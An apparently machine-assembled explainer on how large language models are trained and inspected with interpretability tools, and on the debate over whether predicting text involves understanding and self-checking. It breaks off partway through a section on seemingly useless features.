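# What Large Language Models Compute Beyond Predicting the Next Word: Concepts and Self-Checking

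## How language models are trained and how researchers look inside them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model on a single task, which is to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Some researchers conclude from this that the models imitate the surface of language without understanding what the words are about or being able to notice their own mistakes. Others think the task leads a model to develop something richer internally. The disagreement is partly empirical, because anyone who has a model's weights can inspect every number it computes while producing an answer. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have learned to interpret some of those numbers,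 and to change them and observe the effects.

### From a sentence to a list of probabilities

Before a language model processes text such as "The cat sat on the", a small program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units the model works with. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has an identifying number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers learned during training.

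Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and sends it up through a stack of layers, often a few dozen of them. The layers add to this vector and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer in two steps:

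h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers have linked it to the recall of facts. The value of the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, and nearly everything else in this subject concerns activations.

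At the bottom of the stack, the vector for the last "the" in our sentence carries little more than the identity of that word. At the top, the model computes its prediction from this one vector, so the vector must by then contain whatever the model has extracted about cats and sitting. A final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "mat", "floor" and "moon", with scores of 2, 1 and −2, the probabilities would be about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and each gets a probability.

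Once the network has produced its list of token probabilities, separate software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the list, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with one sample from it. Bland prose, for instance, often comes from cautious settings in the software that picks the tokens.

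### The training loss

Training text supplies its own answers. As *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lays out, "The cat sat on the mat" yields one exercise after another: "The" should lead to "cat", "The cat" to "sat", and so on. For each exercise the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the training loss is the average over all N of them:

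L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct next token)

(*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the same quantity as a sum without the 1/N, which makes no difference to which weights are best.)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave the correct token a probability of 0.01. The average loss for these two tokens is 2.65. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears zero, so it is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

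The loss can't reach zero, because text can often continue in more than one reasonable way. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of "the cat sat on the", where "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable next words. If those three were equally likely and nothing else could follow, the best possible predictor would give each a probability of one third, and its average loss would be log 3, about 1.10, even though it had made no mistake. A low probability for a token may mean only that there were several good ways to continue, so a model's probabilities can be a misleading measure of its confidence in a fact.

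When the model gives "mat" too little probability, the correction also runs back through attention to the computations at "cat" and "sat". Training therefore favours computations at each position that help predict not only the next token but also tokens much further along.

### What "next-token prediction" refers to

People use the phrase "predicting the next word" to describe a language model's training objective, the form of its output, and the computation that connects input to output. These three things can vary separately.

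*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) develops multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict tokens several places ahead as well as the next one. The finished model can still write one token at a time. Reinforcement learning scores whole responses instead of training the model to predict a given text, but the model still writes one token at a time. Diffusion language models, which are less common, do not produce their tokens in sequence.

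The loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, not on how it computes them. For example, one network might complete "Nine plus nine makes" by recalling the stored phrase, while another might carry out an addition that also works for sums it has never met. If both give "eighteen" the same probability, they get the same loss on this example. The fact that a model produces its output one token at a time doesn't show how it computes that output either. The LessWrong post compares this to driving, where any journey consists of single turns whether or not the driver has a destination in mind.

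*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses evolution to illustrate the difference between what a model is trained to do and how it does it. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander's best evidence is a case in which the model's task is to predict one token, the line break at the end of a line of text, but nobody could have inferred its method from that objective. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude tracks its place in the line with values that lie along a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares them with the line's length by a kind of rotation.

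The argument shows that the training objective leaves open how a model predicts the next token, but not that the model's computation deserves to be called understanding. An enormous table of stored phrases would also count as a next-token predictor. Researchers have to look inside a given model to find out which kind of computation it performs.

### Post-training

Training starts with predicting text, but this is only "one stage", as Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then begin post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the weights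 to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. Developers give "reasoning" models further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes out its working at length and receives a reward for a correct result.

After post-training, the model's probabilities are closer to a set of habits that training has rewarded, and no longer forecast what a writer on the internet would have put next. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top. The official app for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 does have a separate filter for politically sensitive topics, but some of the model's refusals are in the weights, and outside groups had to retrain or edit the weights to remove them.

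Post-training also changes a model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, compares a base model with its post-trained version. In the post-trained model, concepts that fit an assistant's reaction, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear in the activations while the model is still processing the user's message.

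Some of Piper's readers answered that all this is just extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. They are right about the form of the output, but "only trained to predict text" describes base models, not the assistants that most people use.

### Reading and changing activations

If a model receives a Spanish paragraph that never mentions Spanish, do its activations represent the language? Does anything in the model depend on that representation?

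The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs many passages through the model, some Spanish and some not, saves the activation at one layer for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and checks it against a threshold. If it sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain information about whether the text is Spanish, in a form that is easy to extract. Probes can also find less obvious things than language. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of the model Llama-3-8B.

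However, the researcher builds the probe, and the model may have no counterpart to it. Spanish and English words have different vectors from the bottom of the network, so a probe could tell them apart even if no later layer used the difference. Srivastav (2026) notes in *Steering the Language Axis* that a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it in writing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a small example of a misleading early signal. Some scrambled inputs looked like French at the bottom of the network through a coincidence of tokens, but by layer 4 the probes gave French a probability below 0.1, and it stayed low from there on.

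To test for use, researchers intervene. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. To make such a vector for French, the researchers behind the *Language-Switching Triggers* paper wrote 30 sentences in English and French, ran each pair through the model, subtracted the English activation from the French one, averaged the 30 differences and scaled the result to length 1. The same recipe works for Spanish. With d for the direction and α for the strength, steering is simply

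h′ = h + αd

Srivastav found language directions with a related statistical method and added them to seven models. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model, adding a direction at layer 17 changed the output from English to text that a language classifier scored as entirely Spanish.

Srivastav used random vectors of the same length in the English–Chinese runs to check whether any strong push could switch the model's language. The Chinese direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random vectors. The strength of the steering also matters. On 200 easy science questions, the same model scored 92.0% without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese 98% of the time and cut the score to 80.5%, mostly because some responses lost the required answer format. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. Steering can therefore show that a direction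 is enough to change the output, but strong steering may also put the model in a state that ordinary text never would.

Ablation goes the other way and removes something. To ablate a direction d of length 1, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) gives (0, 4). In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, to find features specific to each language, then removed the top two per layer. The next-token loss rose substantially on text in that language and hardly at all on text in others. This is good evidence that the model relies on the Portuguese features, for example, to predict Portuguese text. Removing the English features, however, had almost no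 effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many features.

The English result shows why a null result from ablation is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on distributed representations and redundant pathways, so a model may still work without a part that it normally uses. A positive result also needs careful interpretation. When Srivastav ablated the language direction at the last layer of a model writing Chinese, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to about 18%, and the output shifted to English. Srivastav interprets this as the model falling back to English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary.

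Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave the model Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt and let the run finish. They repeated this for each layer across 200 such pairs.

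Patching at layers up to 11 changed little, and the model's most likely output was still the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it was "limone", Italian for "lemon", and at later layers it was "libro", Italian for "book". The copied activation evidently carried the output language some layers before it carried the concept to translate. Separating language from meaning required comparing results across layers, because a patch copies everything in the vector at once.

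Anthropic researchers applied these ideas to the Spanish passage using the J-lens, a method that finds directions tied to particular words. They swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a question about the passage. The model then answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the model's activations about equally often in every task, so reading the activations alone would not have revealed the difference. Presumably the model writes using some other representation of the language that the swap didn't affect.

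## The case that predicting text involves no understanding and no checking

People who deny that language models understand text make several different claims. The linguist Emily Bender argues that text contains no meaning for a model to learn, and she and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that produces language without meaning anything by it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that models lack a dependable internal picture of the situation they are writing about. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a model writing one token at a time can't recover from a mistake, which means long answers are bound to fail. Experiments on activations are much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

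### The octopus argument

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, published the argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish the form of language, the part one can observe (ink, sound, bytes), from its meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand e is to work out i. Intentions usually concern something outside language. For example, a person who says "open the window" wants the window opened. The text used to train a model contains an enormous number of expressions, but not the intentions behind them.

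In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which can't see either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is superb at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and treats them as roughly interchangeable. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself, posing as B.

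For a while this works, because most of the messages are small talk and a reply need only fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope and couldn't pick either out from a row of objects. But B used to answer messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A accepts the reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. A useful answer requires knowing what sticks and bears are like, so the octopus can't give one.

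The argument depends on the premise that a learner can't learn what expressions refer to from the patterns among them unless its training data somehow include the things themselves. Bender told TIME that hoping otherwise is "expecting magic". Opponents reply that the data include those things indirectly, since facts about bears, for example, affect what people write about bears.

The bear scene was also a prediction about behaviour, and that prediction no longer holds. Bender and Koller tried a version of A's plea on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but a current chatbot gives sensible advice. This doesn't refute their argument, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training text includes a great deal about bears. A defender can say that the chatbot does what the octopus did, with far more messages to draw on. The argument then depends on the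 definition of meaning, regardless of what the model says.

Bender and Koller allow an exception. They imagine a model trained only on Java programs and then asked to run one. They argue that it could not produce the correct output because it has seen no examples of what programs do. But if the training text included tests that state a program's expected result, the model would have a weak connection to what code means and might learn from it. Developers now reward reasoning models for correct answers, and many models train on images as well as text. The octopus argument therefore applies most clearly to base models trained on text alone.

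People disagree about how much difference the extra training makes. In *🎯🦜* (2026), the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the critics, considers a model that can look up whether a train has left the station. He thinks this makes the model more useful but changes little about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text.

### Stochastic parrots

A year after the octopus argument, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) considered the people who read a model's output. Most of the paper concerns the problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. It introduces the parrot comparison while explaining why people mistake generated text for the words of someone who means them.

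The authors start from ordinary conversation, in which two people share some common ground, intend to convey something, and keep track of each other's beliefs. Readers likewise form a partial picture of an absent writer and what that person takes for granted, and they do this with any fluent text, including a language model's. But the authors argue that a model's text rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind, so readers themselves supply any coherence they find in it. They conclude that a language model is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how those forms tend to combine and not by what they mean.

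One of their examples is an answer from GPT-3, a 2020 model, about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company. The answer gives him a birth year, a seat in parliament and a military career from Chechnya to Ukraine. It is all written in the tone of a reference work, so a reader can't tell from the tone which details are true and which are invented.

The paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao published a clear example in 2019. BERT, an early transformer, scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, three points below untrained people, but it relied on cues such as the word "not". When Niven and Kao rebuilt the test so that the cues no longer favoured either answer, BERT did no better than guessing. This is strong evidence about BERT on that test, but much weaker support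 for the paper's general statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place", because a different model might solve the same problems by a better method.

The parrot description assumes that a system trained on how forms combine learns nothing else. That is true of an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the few words before it using a table of counts. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, contends that the paper takes a fair description of n-gram models and applies it to transformers, which work differently. According to the post, one version of the claim can be true only if a transformer has no meaningful internal states and no world model (an internal representation of the situation a text describes).

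Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since described the phrase as a name for a mistake in reasoning. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell, 2026), she says that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that models are intelligent because they produce it. This is a fair warning, but it is a weaker claim than the one from 2021, because it leaves open whether other evidence could show that models are intelligent.

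One of the paper's authors, in a passage that *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes, also rejects the idea that a parrot must replay memorised passages. The author says that "stochastic" refers to the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which uses randomly chosen batches of text, and that "parroting" refers to learning by next-token prediction. The finished model then uses its "learned representations" to parrot short spans that are likely to come next. The author therefore grants that models have representations, and describes them as information about which sequences a piece of text tends to occur in. Experiments are needed to find out whether they contain anything more.

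In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender objects to the term "AI" because, she argues, it does not name one coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. The 2021 definition covers language models only, and Mitchell denies in a title that it applies to "AI" in general. Bender has taken a stronger position on language models themselves, arguing in a debate reported in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* that they do not really understand.

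Some sympathetic readers emphasize other points. Salvaggio takes a stochastic parrot to be, roughly, a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Of the three things the 2021 paper says language models lack, he finds it hardest to deny that they have a model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader. In *on flocks*, he stops using the parrot to describe agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as writing.

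### Marcus on world models

Marcus objects to the way neural networks generalise. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he describes a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x. The networks received a number in binary and should have returned the same number. After training on even numbers only, they gave the right answer for some even numbers they had never seen, but failed systematically on odd ones.

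Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training examples fit two rules equally well: "copy every digit", and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0". A network that follows the second rule turns 7 (111 in binary) into 6 (110). Marcus concludes that these networks interpolate well between their examples but extrapolate badly beyond them, which he describes as approximating a function without learning it.

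He believes that language models have the same weakness, and he cites *GSM-Symbolic*, an October 2024 paper by Apple researchers that tested models on altered school mathematics problems. Models did worse when only the numbers had changed, and adding a single irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores by up to 65%.

In a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, Marcus traced such failures to the lack of a persistent, stable world model that updates as things change. An ordinary chess program has such a model, since it stores which piece is on which square and updates that record after each move. Marcus observes that a language model can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves during a game.

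Marcus also uses river-crossing puzzles as an example. In the best-known one, a man must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair together. If the question includes only a man, a goat and a boat, one trip is enough, but a model that follows the famous puzzle may send the man back for a cabbage that isn't in the question. Marcus told Hoffmann that models make such mistakes because they have no real representation of what a man, a woman or a boat is.

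Marcus said in the interview that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning, but language models have since written new mathematical proofs that proof-checking software accepts. Newer models also tend to correctly answer particular trick questions that earlier models got wrong. Marcus can fairly reply that the training data may have included a well-known puzzle and its solution. The test he has proposed since 2014 avoids this problem by using new films. A system has to watch one, follow what is going on, and explain why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny.

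Identifying the cause of a mistake is harder. A model that makes an illegal chess move may have no representation of the board, one that was accurate for twenty moves and then decayed, or an accurate one that had too little influence on the choice of move. Marcus's argument depends on the first explanation, but we can't tell from the move alone which is right. Correct answers are ambiguous too, since a model can reach them by recall.

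### Errors that accumulate

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented his argument in talks in 2023. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. A lower error rate only delays the collapse:

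| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign of the models.

The probability that an answer contains no errors is the product of (1 − e_t) over all its tokens, where e_t is the chance of an error at token t when every earlier token was right. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. But the steep drop in the table also depends on e_t staying about the same from token to token, and many tokens have almost no risk of error, such as the second half of a familiar name. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer have a real chance of being wrong, and that chance is 1% for each, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time.

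LeCun's formula also treats every wrong token as final, but a model can write that its last step was mistaken and redo it. Unless it does this by luck, it must have some way to detect the mistake.

A language model's output probabilities are a poor way to check its answers. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. Software that always picks the most likely token writes "Sydney". If the model has nothing else to go on, checking again produces the same ranking and no reason to prefer "Canberra". The 0.6 does show that the prediction was divided, but a correct answer with several good phrasings can also get a low probability. The software can write a token that the model ranked below another only if it draws tokens at random. Once "Sydney" is written, the model has to continue a text that contains it, and such texts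 often go on as if it were true.

To catch the mistake, the model would need a second-order signal, an internal evaluation of the answer that is at least partly independent of the process that produced it. Sceptics assume that the model has no such signal. Marcus told Hoffmann that these systems can't do basic fact-checking, and that telling them not to hallucinate doesn't reliably work.

Bender went further in a 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because models answer far more questions correctly than a random device would. A more defensible claim is that text prediction favours likely text, and likely text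 is true only to the extent that the writers of the training data were right.

### What findings inside a model would count against these arguments

The claim that models do no checking is the easiest to test. To refute it, researchers would have to find information in a model's activations about whether its answer is right, beyond what the token probabilities reveal. This information would give the model a basis for detecting its own errors. LeCun's conclusion would still hold if the model never used it. To refute that conclusion, researchers would also have to show that models go back and correct their errors often enough to keep long answers accurate.

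Researchers could refute Marcus's statement that models have no representation of a man or a boat by finding one and showing that altering it changes the model's answers. His claim about world models is harder to refute because it concerns reliability. Finding an internal chessboard in one small network would show that training on sequences can produce a world model. Marcus could still ask for one that stays accurate through a long game, changes when the text reports a change, and works in situations unlike those in the training data.

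The same kind of evidence can test the 2021 parrot paper's claim that a language model's text rests on no model of the world or of the reader. An internal representation of either that the language model uses to choose its words would contradict the claim. Such evidence can't settle the paper's points about intent and accountability. Whether anyone answers for a text, for example, depends on people and companies, not on activations. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, defend the parrot metaphor on similar grounds. They object to critics who soften their position as models become more capable, because they think the issue is what kind of process the models carry out and who bears the burden of it.

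Internal evidence may have no bearing on the octopus argument. Suppose a researcher looked inside the octopus and found a detailed structure in which "coconut" is related to "palm", and "rope" to "knot", much as the things themselves are related. Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus built all of it from messages and still couldn't pick out a coconut. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend, which is usually something outside language, and inspecting the octopus alone can't establish that relation. Someone who thinks the structure would amount to understanding is using the word differently, and measuring activations can't settle which use is right.

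## The case that predicting text well requires modelling what it is about

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, agree with the sceptics that language models learn by predicting the next word. But they argue that a model can only become very good at this by working out what the text is about, so training it to predict also teaches it to understand.

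### The detective novel

Hinton told CBS News that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences" (*"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023). He contrasts language models with old-fashioned autocomplete, which suggests "chips" after "fish and" because it has counted how often the three words occur together. In *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), Hinton describes a modern model as turning words into features, letting the features interact, and using the results to predict the features of the next word, a process he calls understanding.

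Whether a language model understands text depends partly on how we define understanding. In 1985, Hinton built a network with about 1,000 weights that predicted the last word of three-word strings in broadly the same way as large language models do. If the process alone counts as understanding, then that network understood its strings, and a transformer that predicts badly also understands text.

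Sutskever's version depends more on how good the predictions are. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. To predict that next word, a reader has to follow the clues, and Sutskever argues that a model that gets better at predicting such words must be understanding more of the text.

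An argument about compression underlies the example. A model can't store every context it might be given. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible contexts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model has to find regularities that cover many contexts, and Sutskever thinks the best ones come from whatever produced the text. He calls text "a projection of the world", and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model could deduce people's thoughts and feelings, among other things, from it.

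Sutskever offers two pieces of evidence. Before transformers existed, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. He also points out that networks trained only on text can report that red is more like orange than like blue, though they have never received an image. He thinks text conveys facts about the visible world slowly, so a model needs a great deal of text to learn them. This is a direct reply to Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which an octopus has only two people's messages to learn from.

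The detective novel is a less convincing example of what training rewards. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects. A model that solves the case instead of guessing reduces its loss on the name by log 5, or 1.61, which is 0.000016 per token averaged over the book. A simpler method, such as favouring the least suspicious character, would achieve part of that reduction. Sutskever's best answer is that the same grasp of the plot helps predict thousands of other tokens, because who did what affects conversations throughout the book.

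In another version of the argument, Hinton says that understanding is "the only way" to predict well. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes this in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). In research meetings, Gelman often responds to a problem with whatever related idea it brings to mind. His colleagues find this useful, but he considers it shallow and quite different from the careful reasoning he sometimes has to do instead. He concludes that good prediction need not require understanding. His evidence is introspective, and one commenter replied that his quick associations draw on years of careful work. Still, Hinton's argument depends on understanding being the only route to good predictions, and Hinton doesn't show that it is.

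### How later tokens train earlier computations

During training, corrections pass back through attention to earlier tokens, so a model can learn to compute something at one token that becomes useful only several tokens later.

In a language with just two equally common strings, "a c d" and "b c e", the second token is always "c", so a model could discard the first letter and still predict "c" perfectly. But the last token depends on the first. A model that still has access to the first letter can reduce its loss on the last token to zero, while a model without it can do no better than give "d" and "e" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69.

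To do this, a transformer's layers can, while processing "a", add a feature to the residual stream that represents "d is coming", even though the next token is "c". When the model reaches "c", attention copies the feature to that position, and the model predicts "d".

The model can also look back. The vector at "a" encodes its own token from the start, so the layers there needn't add anything about "d". Attention at "c" retrieves the "a", and the MLP at "c" converts it into a prediction of "d". The loss is zero in both cases, so the model can meet the training objective with or without the forward-looking feature.

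A recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and passes a single vector to the next step, so its vector after "a" has to differ from its vector after "b". *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that a transformer is under no inherent pressure to compress the past into one summary, because it can look back at any earlier token.

Its authors add that pressure with a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which also trains the model's current activation to predict its next one. The goal is a belief state, a summary of the text so far that supports predictions about the whole future as good as those from the full text. In symbols, b is a belief state if, for any quantity f that depends on the future tokens,

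E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | all tokens so far]

In the two-string language, "the next token is c" is a perfect summary for predicting one token, but it isn't a belief state, because it leaves out whether "d" or "e" will follow.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary transformers form belief states even without an extra objective. They used artificial data from hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate the correct belief states. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

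One of their illustrations is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer starts at an unknown point and sees "01", those must be the fixed 0 and the fixed 1, so the random bit is next. For an observer who sees "10", the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next. Both observers give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but they should have different beliefs about what comes after it. If the next token is 0, the first observer can be certain that another 0 will follow, and the second can be certain of a 1.

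The observer's belief is a list of probabilities η, one for each hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a token x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's tokens, then used linear regression to find a plane in its 64-dimensional activations that matched the triangle. The points in that plane closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training.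 It remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

The Mess3 result leaves open whether the transformer represents more than its next prediction, because similar beliefs in that process give similar next-token probabilities. A better test is a second process, Random-Random-XOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 beliefs, many of which give identical next-token predictions. In the trained transformer, the distances between representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

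The researchers could recover these 36 beliefs only by joining the activations from all the layers. It makes sense that the last layer wasn't enough on its own, since it only has to supply the next token's probabilities and can drop any distinction that doesn't affect them.

Shai and colleagues explain the result much as the two-string language suggests. A distinction that is useless now may be needed later, so a model that discards it will eventually predict worse. Recurrent networks provably must keep all such distinctions in their state to predict as well as possible. The researchers only hypothesise that the same holds for transformers, and they cite a counterexample to the claim that transformers must represent beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Training still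 seems to favour the linear solution.

These worlds were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The researchers also read the beliefs off the activations without altering the activations, so they didn't show that the transformer uses these beliefs or updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

The training data in Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) look much more like English. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the steering had a 95% chance of keeping the same direction and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

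A linear readout of the new model's activations identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with about one in eight for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the steered model and the switching rule. The fit to the ideal observer's full beliefs was moderate (R² = 0.49). A comparison model trained on documents in which the steering jumped between directions at random reached 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognising each direction's influence on the text.

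The ring itself is better evidence that the model had learned the switching rule. When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. This could have been an artefact, since activations just after a switch may still carry traces of the neighbouring direction, so Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only text from before the first switch. The ring was still there, though it was no longer the most prominent pattern. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the comparison models.

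### Features with no immediate use

Belief-state experiments show what a trained network contains, but not which part of the training signal put it there. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace features that a perfect predictor of the next token could do without. They split the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, into three parts for any given position:

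∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later positions that read this one through attention, as when "d" trains a feature at "a". The shared part exists because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If training develops a computation because it helps at one position, the computation also runs at positions where it has no use.

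To see what pre-caching contributes, the researchers used "myopic" training, which stops corrections from running back through attention to earlier positions. In one task, the model is given a series of random tokens and has to produce the ones that most often came straight after "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first layer marks every token that follows an "A". Those marks don't help predict the next random token, so myopic training doesn't train the model to make them, and the myopic models never learned the task.

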